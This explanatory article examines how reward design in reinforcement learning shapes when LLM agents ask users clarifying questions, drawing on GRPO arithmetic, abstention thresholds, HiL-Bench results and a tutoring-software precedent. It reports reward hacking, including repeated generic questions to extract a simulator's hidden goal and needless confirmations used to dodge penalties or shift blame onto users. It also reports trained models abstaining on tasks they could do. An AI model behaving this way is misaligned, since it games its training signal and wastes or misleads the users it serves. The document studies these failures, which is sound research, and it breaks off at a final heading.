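# How rewarding or penalising questions distorts the way AI agents ask for help

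## What changes when asking for help is rewarded

A language-model agent is a program in which a language model uses tools to carry out tasks, such as searching, reading files, filling in forms and making payments. People's instructions often leave out something the agent needs, so it must guess or ask. Developers can train this choice with reinforcement learning, which scores an agent's attempts and makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. If questions affect the score, the agent can learn to ask questions that raise its score without helping the person, or to hardly ask at all.

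Suppose a user asks an agent to book a flight from Boston to Chicago on Thursday, using their usual card. The agent finds two sensible options. One lands at 10:40 and costs $290, and the other lands at 16:15 and costs $170. The user gave no arrival deadline, and there is none in the profile or calendar that the agent can read. "Do you need to be in Chicago by a particular time?" is a useful question because the right ticket depends on the answer.

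This booking is a *should-ask task* because it lacks information that the agent needs and can get only from the user. If the user had added "any time is fine, take the cheapest", it would have been a *should-act task*, which the agent can complete properly without asking. An agent's *ask rate* is the share of tasks on which it asks at least one question. It should be high on should-ask tasks and low on should-act tasks, so a single overall rate is a poor measure of whether the agent asks when it should.

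The standard term for a question's usefulness is *value of information*, meaning how much the answer can be expected to improve the results of the agent's later decisions. An answer that could not change any decision has no value in this sense. If the agent would buy the same ticket for a wedding as for a conference, asking about the purpose of the trip only takes up the user's time. A question is worth asking when its value outweighs the time it takes from the user.

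### Four ways to get it wrong

*Escape-hatch asking* is asking a question whose answer the agent does not need, to avoid the risk of acting. Suppose the user did say that any time is fine and the cheapest ticket will do. The agent finds the $170 flight and writes, "Before I book, can you confirm that 16:15 works for you?" If the scoring lets the agent stop there, asking avoids the risk of losing reward for a wrong booking. The behaviour is easy to miss because it looks like prudence, and some purchases do deserve a confirmation.

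A *formulaic question* is an offer or permission request that follows a fixed pattern regardless of the situation. For example, an agent might ask "Shall I go ahead?" before every step, or offer to look for a hotel after every booking, even when the user is flying home.

A *redundant question* is one the agent could answer from its context or by using its tools. For example, "Which city are you leaving from?" is redundant if the user's first message named Boston as the departure city. So is a question about seat preference if the user's profile lists one.

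*Help-avoidance* is the opposite habit, in which an agent learns not to ask even when the benefit of an answer would outweigh the drawbacks of asking. For example, the agent buys the $170 ticket without asking, and the user is still in the air when their meeting starts. One such booking is little evidence of the habit, since the guess may have been a reasonable risk. *Not Every User Says It All* (2026), a study of training with imperfect simulated users, reports that agents acted without confirmation after training. The paper's main concern is the effect on people who describe their needs incompletely, who are often those with the least technical experience.

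### How a score becomes a habit

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines the terms used here. The *policy* is the language model, which chooses what to do next given everything so far. The *reward* is a number that scores the model's output, and language models usually receive it only at the end. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task during training, here the whole conversation from the user's request to the booking.

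Many projects on asking use GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It runs the same task several times and scores each rollout against the others. The result is the *advantage*, which sets how strongly training reinforces what happened in that rollout. In its usual form,

advantage = (reward of this rollout − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose the agent attempts the original booking eight times, with a reward of 1 for the right flight and 0 for the wrong one. In four rollouts it asks about the deadline, and three of those succeed. In the other four it guesses, and one succeeds. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each success has an advantage of +1 and each failure −1. The advantages sum to +2 for the asking rollouts and −2 for the guessing rollouts. Training therefore makes the agent more likely to ask,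 even though the reward depends only on which flight it books.

In the should-act version, the user wants the cheapest ticket at any hour. All eight rollouts book it, four of them after a needless question, and the designer has added a bonus of 0.1 for asking. The rewards are 1.1 with the question and 1.0 without it, the standard deviation is 0.05, and the advantages are again +1 and −1. The bonus therefore produces advantages as large as the difference between the right flight and the wrong one did before. Some variants of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation, so the advantages stay small. With the division, a small reward term for questions can dominate on tasks where the agent already succeeds every time.

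If no rollout in a group contains a question, comparing the rollouts can't show that asking would have worked better, so an agent that has stopped asking can stay that way.

Training takes thousands of conversations, too many for human volunteers, so a *user simulator* answers the agent instead. The simulator is a program, usually another language model, that plays the user. The designer typically gives it the user's full goal but hides that goal from the agent. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) trains against a fixed simulator that knows what the user intends. Simulators do not get tired of questions, so training accounts for a real user's annoyance only if the designer writes it into the reward.

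Rewards for asking can also lead to *reward hacking*, in which the policy collects reward through a shortcut that the designer did not intend. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) reports a clear case. Its preliminary experiments rewarded the agent for the information it obtained, and the simulator was so cooperative that it answered "Is there any additional information you would like to provide?" by revealing the next part of its hidden goal. The agent soon did little but repeat such questions, which earned high reward in training but failed on more complex tasks that called for precise requirements. To fix this, the paper used a stricter simulator for training.

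### Where asking enters the reward

The most direct way to reward asking for help is to give a bonus for each useful question. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), which tests agents on database and software tasks with deliberately missing information, trained a model with a reward of +0.3 for each question that addressed one of the registered gaps and −0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated question. Under this scheme, a question earns a positive reward on average if it has more than a one in four chance of addressing a gap. The paper also added an end-of-task reward for the share of gaps the agent had asked about, with a condition to stop the agent from gaining reward by never asking.

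Other bonuses depend on how much the user's reply helps. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* rewards the final answer and adds a term for how much the user's reply raises the probability that a second, frozen model assigns to the correct answer. Rewarding information has its own loophole, which *InfoPO* (2026) calls "open-question reward hacking". A *generic open question*, such as "Could you tell me more?", names no particular missing fact. It may draw a long reply and greatly change the agent's next step without supplying the fact the task needs.

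Scoring questions with a judge rewards an agent for how good its questions look. *SpeakRL* (Acikgoz, Oh and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to grade each clarification question on qualities such as relevance, clarity and specificity. It added a format reward for output with a reasoning passage and a marked question in the right order, but gave no reward for completing the task. As the paper defines it, an agent gets the full format reward only if it asks a question, so one that correctly sees nothing to ask scores lower.

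The results were still good. Task success with simulated users rose from about 26% to 46%, and the average conversation shrank from 8.1 turns to 5.8, which suggests the agent wasn't padding its dialogues. The training data probably helped, because Acikgoz and colleagues built it around ambiguous requests and kept only dialogues in which clarification led to success, so asking a question was nearly always the right move. They warn that without a penalty for unnecessary questions, the same reward could encourage reward hacking in other settings. It is also unclear how much the judge contributed, because a simpler method, trained on pairs of dialogues with and without clarification, reached almost the same success rate.

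*Safe credit* is reward, or escape from a penalty, that an agent gets for asking or abstaining regardless of the final result. A bonus or a judge's score for asking is safe credit if the agent keeps it even after booking the wrong flight. Safe credit can also arise without a rule about questions. If a grader gives 1 for the right booking, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for a conversation that ends without a booking, the agent can avoid the −1 by ending on a question.

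A *question cost*, an amount subtracted from the reward for each question, pushes in the opposite direction. *PACT* (2026), a system for robots that assist people, states the cost openly. Writing *c* for the cost, one version of its training uses this scheme:

| | The question is needed | The question is not needed |
|---|---|---|
| The robot asks | 1 − *c* | −*c* |
| The robot does not ask | −1 | 1 |

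A robot scores highest when it acts correctly without asking. But a robot that asks can lose at most *c*, the penalty for asking, while one that stays silent can lose a whole point. If *c* is small, the robot can still ask in order to avoid the larger penalty.

The penalty for asking questions can also be implicit. *Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (2025) describes discounting, in which the final reward shrinks with every turn. With a factor of 0.9 per turn, a perfect result after three questions earns about 0.73 instead of 1. Yang and colleagues note that language-model training commonly sets this factor to 1, which removes the penalty.

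*When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) shows the effect of penalising questions in dialogues where the user's words could refer to several objects. One model answered correctly 78.2% of the time, close to the 79.2% of a baseline that never asks, but earned a reward of only 0.486 against the baseline's 0.584. Most of its questions were offers to add an item to the cart or to help with something else, and they did not improve its accuracy. In one GRPO training run with the same reward, the agent stopped asking second questions after about 8,000 episodes. By the end, it answered after a single question in 84% of the dialogues that needed two or three. GRPO runs did not generally fail this way, so the reward made this failure possible but not certain.

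Human preference ratings reward or penalise questions by an amount that no one states as a number. Annotators compare two replies, and a separate model learns to give the preferred one a higher score, which then serves as the reward. An annotator might compare "Do you need to arrive by a particular time?" with "Done, you're booked for $170", without seeing that the booking makes the user miss a meeting. They may prefer the finished job, or they may like the careful tone of the question. Across many annotators, these preferences add up to a bonus or penalty for asking.

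The remaining option is to reward only the final result. This is the baseline for judging the other arrangements, because it neither rewards nor penalises questions directly. A question increases the agent's reward only if it leads to a better booking. A useless question that does no harm doesn't lower the reward, so the agent has no reason to drop it.

The baseline does not guarantee that an agent learns to ask well either. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) used GRPO to train a model to question new users about their preferences, rewarding it only for how well its final response suited them. The model settled into fixed sequences of questions, regardless of the replies. On AIME, a set of competition mathematics problems, it never adapted its questions. Its final responses reached 55–76% of the level possible with full knowledge of the user, compared with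 77–87% for a method that learned an explicit model of preferences from more detailed feedback. The paper attributes the failure to the sparse reward, since one number at the end does not show which question helped. That is plausible, but the two methods differed in more than their feedback, and the paper identifies a cleaner comparison that has yet to be run.

### The precedent in tutoring software

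Schoolchildren showed similar distortions in the early 2000s, when Vincent Aleven, Kenneth Koedinger and their colleagues studied how pupils used the Geometry Cognitive Tutor. The program guides pupils through problems step by step and gives increasingly explicit hints on request, until the last one gives the answer away. *In vivo experiments on whether supporting metacognition in intelligent tutoring systems yields robust learning*, by Koedinger, Aleven and colleagues, describes two opposite faults. In *help abuse*, pupils skipped the explanations to reach the answer, and they went all the way to the last hint in 82% of the episodes in which they asked for a hint. In *help avoidance*, pupils resisted help they clearly needed. After several errors on a step, they were more likely to try again than to ask for a hint.

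The researchers detected both faults automatically by running a set of rules over logs of pupils' actions. Some rules modelled good help-seeking, and others, called "bug rules", matched particular kinds of bad help-seeking. The first version had 57 rules and classed 72% of all actions as unproductive.

That figure is high partly because of the model's rules. The early model required pupils to take their time before every step, but the researchers relaxed this rule when they found in the logs that fast answers on familiar steps went with large learning gains. *Towards Tutoring Metacognition*, by Roll, Aleven and colleagues, reports a later classroom study in which the model classed 17% of actions as errors, though those pupils were also receiving feedback on their help-seeking. Pupils who made more errors still learned less (a correlation of −0.42). The rate also depends on how requests are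 counted. LearnLab's *Help abuse* cites a study that found abuse of hints in 36% of actions, or 14% if a burst of rapid requests counts as one. Anyone who measures an agent's questions must also decide whether to count a burst as one question or several.

The tutor's scoring helps to explain the avoidance. The tutor estimated a pupil's skill from only the first action on each step. A correct guess earned full credit, and a wrong guess was penalised no more than a request for a hint, so guessing first could not lead to a lower score than asking for a hint. Roll and colleagues list "Making an error is better than asking for a hint" among pupils' faulty beliefs, and although this belief was bad for learning, it was close to correct about the scoring.

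The lesson also mattered more than the pupil for "gaming the system", the wider habit of exploiting a tutor's help and feedback to get through without learning. Differences between lessons accounted for 55% of the variation in gaming, while stable differences between pupils accounted for at most 16%. Lessons differ in many ways besides their scoring, so these figures don't show that incentives caused the gaming.

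The comparison with agents is limited because a tutor is meant to help pupils learn. A hint that gives away the answer defeats that purpose, whereas a booking agent does nothing wrong by getting the answer from its user. The attempt to correct the pupils is still relevant to any reward for good asking. When the researchers added messages that flagged bad help-seeking, pupils made fewer help-seeking errors, and Roll and colleagues found that they were still spending longer on hints a month later. But they learned no more geometry than pupils who had never seen the messages.

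## Predicting from the reward when an agent will ask

Before training starts, a designer can work out much of what a reward will encourage by comparing the agent's expected reward for acting immediately with its expected reward for asking first and then acting. If asking has a higher expected reward on tasks that need no question, or a lower one on tasks that do, the reward needs changing.

### The break-even point

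Say that a correct result earns 1, a wrong result loses λ (a penalty the designer chooses, possibly 0), and each question costs *c*. Write *p* for the agent's chance of success if it acts now, and *q* for its chance if it asks first. The expected rewards are

acting now = *p* − λ(1 − *p*)

asking, then acting = *q* − λ(1 − *q*) − *c*

and subtracting one from the other gives

gain from asking = (1 + λ)(*q* − *p*) − *c*.

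Asking therefore pays when *q* − *p*, the improvement in the chance of success, is larger than *c* ÷ (1 + λ).

In the Boston-to-Chicago example, the agent booked the right flight one time in four when it guessed and three times in four when it asked about the deadline. If a right ticket earns 1 and a wrong ticket earns 0, asking raises the expected reward as long as the penalty for the question is below 0.5. If a wrong ticket loses 1 point instead, that limit rises to 1. A heavier penalty for mistakes therefore makes asking more attractive, even if the designer doesn't change the reward for questions.

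If the user has already said that any time is fine, the answer changes nothing, so *q* equals *p* and the gain from asking is −*c*. On such a task, any penalty, however small, favours silence, and any bonus (a negative *c*) favours asking. If *c* is 0, the two options tie.

To estimate *p* and *q*, the designer can run the untrained model on the same tasks twice, first without the missing fact and then with it in the prompt. The second success rate is roughly an upper limit on *q*, because a real question can ask about the wrong thing or get a vague reply.

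The same comparison works for rewards of other shapes. PACT gives its assistive robot 1 − *c* for a needed question and −*c* for a needless one, where *c* is the penalty for asking. Silence scores 1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong. If *s* is the chance that the question is needed, asking scores *s* − *c* on average and silence scores 1 − 2*s*, so asking scores higher when *s* exceeds (1 + *c*) ÷ 3. When *c* is 0.1, that threshold is about 37%. Just above it, the reward favours asking even though nearly two questions in three would be needless.

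Some designers scale down the reward after a question instead of subtracting from it. *Clarification as Supervision* (2025) trains a model to describe images to a second model, which must answer questions about them. A correct answer earns 1 if the description was enough and 0.7 if the second model needed a clarification, while a wrong answer earns 0. The discount is meant to make the descriptions more complete, so it trains the model that supplies the information.

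If the same payoffs were applied to an agent that can ask questions, they would favour asking whenever 0.7*q* is greater than *p*. On hard tasks, this gives different results from a fixed penalty of 0.3 per question. If asking would raise the chance of success from 5% to 10%, the fixed penalty would outweigh the benefit, but under the discounted reward, asking raises the expected reward from 0.05 to 0.07. The discount reduces the agent's reward only when it succeeds, so the expected penalty for asking is small on tasks it expects to fail.

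### Chow's threshold

The calculation changes if the agent can stop without acting. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and a conversation that ends with no answer earns 0. Acting now beats stopping when

*p* − λ(1 − *p*) > 0, which rearranges to *p* > λ ÷ (1 + λ).

With a penalty of 1, the agent should act only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The threshold rises to 75% with a penalty of 3 and 90% with a penalty of 9. This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who published an analysis of recognition systems that can decline to answer in 1970. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) reverses the formula, which is more convenient for designers because they can choose the threshold *t* and set the penalty to *t* ÷ (1 − *t*).

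Chow's threshold does not contain *q*, so the comparison between acting and stopping does not depend on whether an answer from the user would help. A sensible-looking reward can therefore produce escape-hatch asking. Take an agent that is 60% likely to be right on a should-act task, with a penalty of 3 for being wrong. Acting now has an expected reward of −0.6. Asking a useless question and then acting earns less than that, by the amount deducted for the question. Asking the useless question and then stopping earns 0, the best of the three.

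A useful question changes the ranking. If the answer would raise the chance of success to 95%, asking and then acting earns 0.8 minus the penalty for the question, which easily beats stopping. This requires a training setup that lets the agent continue after asking. If every rollout ends at the first question, the agent never gets to use the answer, so useful and useless questions both earn 0.

Designers often set this threshold without meaning to. *TIAR* (2026), a method for training models to abstain, points out that the common scheme of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer fixes it at 50% whatever the task. TIAR instead varies the reward for abstaining according to how the other attempts at the same problem went. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt failed and 0 if half succeeded. That is reasonable for abstention, but I would not use it unchanged to reward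 asking for help. An agent can fail every attempt at a task that is difficult but needs no clarification, and it would then earn a safe reward for asking on a should-act task.

Rewarding an agent for withholding an answer when none exists also raises the threshold. *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* (2026) studies agents that query medical databases, where some requests have no answer in the data. Withholding an answer earns 1 on those requests and 0 on the rest, but the paper applies Chow's threshold as if withholding always earned 0. Including the reward gives a threshold of (λ + *u*) ÷ (1 + λ), where *u* is the chance that the request is unanswerable. With a penalty λ of 1 and *u* at 20%, the threshold rises from 50% to 60%.

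### Tasks with several hidden gaps

Real tasks often lack more than one fact. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, which the data company Scale AI published in April 2026, has 300 tasks with three to five gaps each. In half of them the agent changes a real codebase, and in the other half it writes a database query in the language SQL. Annotators took the tasks from existing benchmarks and removed or obscured information:

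- 42% of the gaps are missing values. One query must count "quick pit stops", but nothing defines quick.
- 36% are ambiguous requests, such as a filter for countries in the Middle East.
- 22% are contradictions. One request asks about schools in northern California and then names southern ones.

The annotators rejected gaps that an agent could fill by searching or by a good guess. A missing port number would not qualify if most developers would try 8080. The annotators also checked that reference models passed each task no more than 5% of the time without help, and that at least one model passed close to 90% of the time with every gap filled. These two pass rates are estimates of *p* and *q*.

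They also show where valuing each question separately goes wrong. An agent that fills one gap out of four still fails the task, so the first answer alone is worth almost nothing, but all four together raise the chance of success by about 0.85. The designer therefore has to compare whole plans. With a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, asking four well-aimed questions raises the expected total reward if the penalty for each is less than about 0.21. An agent that has not yet learned to ask all four cannot tell from the final result that its first question was good.

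Agents ask questions through a tool called ask_human, which uses a language model to compare each question with the list of gaps. If the question targets one of the gaps, the model returns the missing detail. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A broad question gets no details, and a question that covers several gaps gets at most one. Scale AI checked the model against human labels and found that it recognised 91% of the relevant questions and wrongly rejected the rest.

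Most gaps become apparent only after the agent starts work. When Scale AI gave Claude Opus 4.6 the task description and ask_human but no database tools, the share of gaps it found fell from 63% to 11%. *p* and *q* therefore change during a task, and an agent that was right to start without asking may need to ask ten steps later.

### Ask-F1 and the training reward

The benchmark measures asking with a score called Ask-F1. *Precision* is the share of the agent's questions that are relevant to a gap. *Recall* is the share of gaps that the agent resolves by asking. Ask-F1 is their harmonic mean:

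Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

The harmonic mean stays low if either precision or recall is low. In the paper's example, an agent resolves four of five gaps but asks 50 questions. Recall is 80%, precision is 4 ÷ 50 = 8%, and Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 ÷ 0.88 = 14.5%.

The formula counts a question as relevant if it targets any gap, even one the agent has already resolved, so an agent can raise its precision by rephrasing an old question. The training reward closes this loophole by treating duplicates as irrelevant. It gives +0.3 for a question that targets a new gap and −0.1 for any other question, and at the end it adds the share of gaps found.

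Counting only the immediate reward or penalty, an agent gains on average from one more question when its chance *r* of hitting a new gap exceeds 25%, because 0.3*r* − 0.1(1 − *r*) is then positive. The true threshold is lower because each new gap also raises the final score. In a task with *k* gaps, asking is worthwhile when *r* exceeds 0.1 ÷ (0.4 + 1/*k*), which is about 14% for three gaps and 17% for five.

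Here is what different agents would earn on a task with five gaps:

| Relevant questions (each finds a new gap) | Irrelevant questions | Training reward | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined |
| 2 | 0 | 1.0 | 57% |
| 4 | 10 | 1.0 | 42% |
| 4 | 46 | −2.6 | 14.5% |
| 5 | 0 | 2.5 | 100% |

The agent that finds four gaps and wastes ten questions earns 4 × 0.3 − 10 × 0.1 + 0.8 = 1.0, the same as an agent that finds two gaps and wastes none, although its Ask-F1 is 15 points lower. With nine wasted questions it would earn more. The paper presents the reward as preserving the goal of Ask-F1, but the two rank agents differently because the reward penalises needless questions less. That is defensible on a benchmark where a single unresolved gap means failure, but harder to defend for an agent whose users have to answer the ten extra questions.

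An agent that never asks earns 0. To discourage this, the paper sets the final score to 0 unless the agent finds at least one gap, but the condition has no effect because the share of gaps found is already 0 when the agent finds none. The reward for good questions is what discourages silence. An agent whose questions hit a gap less than about 14% of the time would earn more by not asking, so a weak model could learn to stop asking before it learned to ask well.

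The reward as described has no term for completing the task. An agent that asks five perfect questions and then submits an empty file earns the same 2.5 as one that also finishes the job. In the terms used here, all of the reward's credit for asking is safe credit. The benchmark reduces this problem because an agent must resolve a task's gaps to pass it, but an agent can resolve them and still fail to complete the task.

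Every training task is also a should-ask task, so the agent gets no practice at recognising a complete request. Adding complete requests might not be enough to prevent needless questions. Suppose half the tasks were complete and the agent could not tell which. If its opening question addressed a gap in 40% of the incomplete ones, it would do so in 20% of all tasks. That is still above the break-even point, so the agent would earn more reward on average by opening every task with a question.

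### What the models did

Elfeki, Trinh and colleagues (2026) reported in *HiL-Bench*, Scale AI's announcement, that the best model in April 2026 passed 38% of the database tasks and 12% of the software tasks. The summary of the paper, *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, gives a range of 4–24% for the two kinds of task combined. The table below separates them and uses the paper's revised figures, which include changes to several precision scores. A model passes a task if at least one of three attempts succeeds.

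| Model | Database tasks passed | Recall | Precision | Software tasks passed | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

When given all the information, the same models passed 86–91% of the database tasks and 67–85% of the software tasks. Their main fault was asking too few questions. GPT-5.3-Codex asked about one question per database task, but the average task had four gaps, so it could have found at most about a quarter of them.

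Precision is above the 25% break-even point in every row, which suggests that the training reward would push all four models to ask more. But the break-even point applies to the next question, and precision is an average over the questions already asked. An agent usually asks its most obvious questions first, so the next one is likely to be worse than average. For logged questions, it is therefore better to calculate the hit rate separately for the first question, the second and so on.

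An agent can also notice a gap and fail to act on it. Elfeki and colleagues report that in 45% (9 of 20) of Claude's "alignment failures", a category that includes pursuing the wrong goal, the model recognised that it was stuck and submitted an answer anyway. Claude had no way to ask in those runs. With the ask_human tool available, the figure was 8 of 20. The numbers are small, but they suggest that having the tool did little to make Claude ask when it recognised that it was stuck.

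Scores have risen sharply since then. On 5 December 2026 the *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard listed Muse Wonder 1.0 at 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 at 77.3 and Grok 4.7 at 76.0. These figures appear to be the percentage of all 300 tasks passed, though the leaderboard does not label its metric. The leaders now score in the range that April's models reached when given all the missing information. Better models explain only part of the rise, because Claude Opus 4.6 also scores higher, at 38.3 on the leaderboard against 24% in April.

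Instructions can greatly change how often agents ask, without any training. *HiL-Dynamics* (Trinh, Luu and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial coding agents on the same benchmark in May. With stricter instructions and an added question tool, OpenAI's Codex went from passing 7% of tasks to 53%, and from 0.5 questions per attempt to 4.7. The instructions included a warning that the agent would fail if it did not ask. Anthropic's Claude Code's pass rate rose only from 3% to 15% with the best instructions Trinh and colleagues found for it. Every task in the benchmark has gaps, so telling an agent to ask is always good advice there, and these gains don't show that the agents became better at judging when to ask.

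### What training changed

Scale AI used its reward to train Qwen3 32B, an open-weight model, on 120 tasks of one kind at a time, and tested it on 30 others. On database tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 18% to 46% and the pass rate from 11% to 24%. On software tasks, Ask-F1 rose from 4% to 21% and the pass rate from 1% to 7%. Precision and recall both improved, so the gain in Ask-F1 did not come only from asking more questions. Training on one kind of task also improved asking on the other, but by less.

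These results show that rewarding questions can improve task success even when the reward doesn't include task success, at least when success depends on the answers. The pass rates come from few tasks, and a gain of six points on 30 tasks means passing about two more. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* concludes that the model learned to detect uncertainty it could not resolve. But the model may have learned only that tasks from this benchmark always contain several gaps, which would carry over from databases to software just as well. Testing it on complete requests would separate the two explanations, since a model that had learned only to expect gaps would keep asking.

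### When the question itself is scored

HiL-Bench's reward depends on whether a question asks about a known gap. SpeakRL, which Acikgoz and colleagues trained on travel and restaurant bookings, scores how good the question looks to a judge. The judge gives 1 for a high-quality question and 0 for a poor one or none. The format reward adds another point, or part of one if the output contains reasoning but no question.

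A well-formed question therefore earns at least 1 point, and 2 if the judge also awards its point. Not asking earns only the partial credit. Asking earns more whatever the values of *p* and *q*, so this reward has no break-even point. A strict judge could withhold its point from a needless question, but the agent would still get the format reward.

The training record fits this prediction. The format reward quickly rose to a stable maximum, which is only possible, given how it is defined, if nearly every output contains a question. In the paper's example, the model reasoned early in training that it had all the information it needed, but later it decided to "ensure everything is clear to avoid any mix-ups". Acikgoz and colleagues treat the early reasoning as a mistake and the later reasoning as progress, which is fair for dialogues they had built to be ambiguous. But the reward would have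 encouraged the same change even if the requests had been complete.

According to its abstract, the paper systematically analyses reward design, but its main comparison is between training methods. Training on pairs of dialogues nearly matched SpeakRL, while training the model to imitate good dialogues raised the success rate by only about three points. The paper has no runs with only the judge's score, only the format reward, or an added penalty for questions, so it is unclear which part of the reward helped. A bonus based on how much the user's reply improves the final answer would at least not reward useless questions.

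### Where the calculation stops

The calculation identifies the behaviour that earns the most reward, but training may not produce that behaviour, because it can reinforce only what the agent happens to try. The calculation also doesn't show how long training will take or which habits the agent will have in the meantime.

It also assumes that the agent's behaviour tracks its real chance of success. Chow's rule is optimal only when the probabilities are calibrated, which is why *Trajectory-Derived Confidence for Reliable, Resource-Aware Clinical Text-to-SQL Agents* corrects the agent's confidence before applying the threshold. If the threshold is 75%, an agent that is right 60% of the time but behaves as if it were right 95% of the time will act when it should stop. A designer who used the true success rate to predict its behaviour would wrongly expect it to stop.

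In experiments on abstaining, some models have departed far from the threshold. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites a case in which models trained with the threshold written in the prompt ignored its value. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a model facing a penalty of 20 should have answered whenever it was more than about 95% likely to be right, but it stopped answering altogether.

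## Asking to avoid the risk of acting

Suppose again that the user wants the cheapest ticket at any hour. If the right booking scores 1, a wrong one scores -1 and no booking scores 0, an agent that would book the wrong ticket more than half the time scores higher on average by ending with a needless question instead of booking.

The agent can avoid the risk of acting by asking a question, which guarantees that 0 on every task and takes much less skill than finding the right flight. The incentive to ask is therefore strongest early in training, when the agent fails most often.

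### How a question passes the decision to the user

Asking can reduce the agent's risk even if the conversation continues. A simulator that has the user's full goal can answer a confirmation question by comparing the proposed booking with that goal. If the agent has picked the wrong flight, the simulator answers no and the agent tries again. During training, asking "Can you confirm?" therefore lets the agent check its choice against the correct answer. This raises the chance of success even when the user's request was complete, so a reward based only on the final result can encourage asking.

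A real user who asked for the cheapest ticket probably hasn't compared the fares and may say yes to whatever the agent proposes. If the proposal is wrong, asking then doesn't catch the mistake, and the user has approved it.

A user's approval can shift the blame for a mistake away from the agent if the grader takes it into account. Suppose an agent loses 1 point for a wrong booking it made alone and nothing for one the user approved first. The agent can avoid the penalty by asking, so it has less reason to compare the fares carefully beforehand. A designer can check for this before training by having the grader score the same wrong booking twice, once with the user's approval and once without. The two scores should match if the original request contained everything the agent needed.

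### What carries over from experiments on abstaining

The strongest experiments on how models avoid the risk of acting are about abstaining, where a model says "I don't know" instead of answering. Abstaining ends the task, but an agent that asks a question can get an answer and continue, so how far the results apply to questions depends on what happens in training after the agent asks.

If every rollout ends at the first question, asking is rewarded in the same way as abstaining, so the results on abstaining apply directly. They apply less closely if the agent earns a bonus for asking regardless of the final result, though the bonus is still a guaranteed reward, like the one for abstaining. They apply even less closely if the rollout continues and only the final result counts, because asking, unlike abstaining, can improve that result.

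Needless asking is also harder to notice than needless abstention, which leaves tasks undone. An agent that asks a question on every task may still complete most of them, so its success rate can be high even while it wastes the user's time.

### One group of eight rollouts

If a wrong result earns −1 and abstaining earns 0, GRPO makes an agent more likely to abstain on a task it nearly always gets wrong. For example, in a group of eight rollouts where six give a wrong result and two abstain, the average reward is −0.75 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each abstention therefore gets an advantage of 0.75 ÷ 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong result gets an advantage of −0.58.

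A designer might try to weaken this effect by lowering the reward for abstaining to −0.9, which is barely better than being wrong. The advantages stay the same:

| Reward for abstaining | Average reward | Standard deviation | Advantage of abstaining | Advantage of a wrong result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.75 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −0.9 | −0.975 | 0.0433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

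As with the 0.1 bonus for needless questions, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the change in size. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) point out in *Honesty Is a Race* that when a group contains only two different rewards, the normalised advantages depend only on how many rollouts received each. If a share *a* of the rollouts abstains, the advantage of abstaining is √((1 − *a*) ÷ *a*), so each abstention is reinforced most strongly when abstaining is rare. With one abstention in eight, the advantage is 2.65.

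When abstaining earns exactly −1, all eight rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from the group. As soon as the reward for abstaining rises above −1, the push towards abstaining goes from zero to full strength.

In *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model, on three sets of factual questions, with separate runs for abstention rewards of −1, −0.9, −0.75, −0.5 and 0. The models answered nearly every question when the reward was −1. The share they answered dropped abruptly at −0.9, and raising the reward further changed it little or inconsistently.

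By Chow's threshold, a model that earns −0.9 for abstaining should answer whenever it is more than 5% likely to be right, and a model that earns 0 should answer whenever it is more than 50% likely to be right. The trained models' behaviour did not change gradually with the reward in this way. In a larger comparison with rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5, the threshold rises from 25% to 50% to 75%, but the share of questions answered varied by less than 5 percentage points in eight of nine combinations of model and dataset. Adjusting this reward would therefore have given a designer almost no control over the model's caution.

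The cancellation in the table is a likely cause of the jump, but confirming this would require a run without the division. The cancellation is exact only when a group has no correct answers. In a group with one correct answer, five wrong ones and two abstentions, the advantage of abstaining is +0.71 when the reward for abstaining is 0, but −0.27 when that reward is −0.9. The result of a training run therefore depends on how many groups have no correct answers.

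In a pilot study for *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) used the common ternary reward, which gives 1 for a correct answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. When they trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions, abstention rose rapidly in the first steps and accuracy fell. They then sorted the rollout groups of two models on two datasets by outcome. Among the groups that mixed abstentions with answers, those with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. Gao and colleagues call the result an "abstention trap", because the model learns to abstain before training has shown which questions it can answer.

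With a batch size of 64, the model soon abstained on every question. The rewards within each group were then equal, so learning stopped. With batch sizes of 128 and 256, accuracy also dropped early in training, but less severely. A designer who tests a reward at only one batch size could therefore miss a collapse that happens at another.

### Why the agent stops acting on tasks it can do

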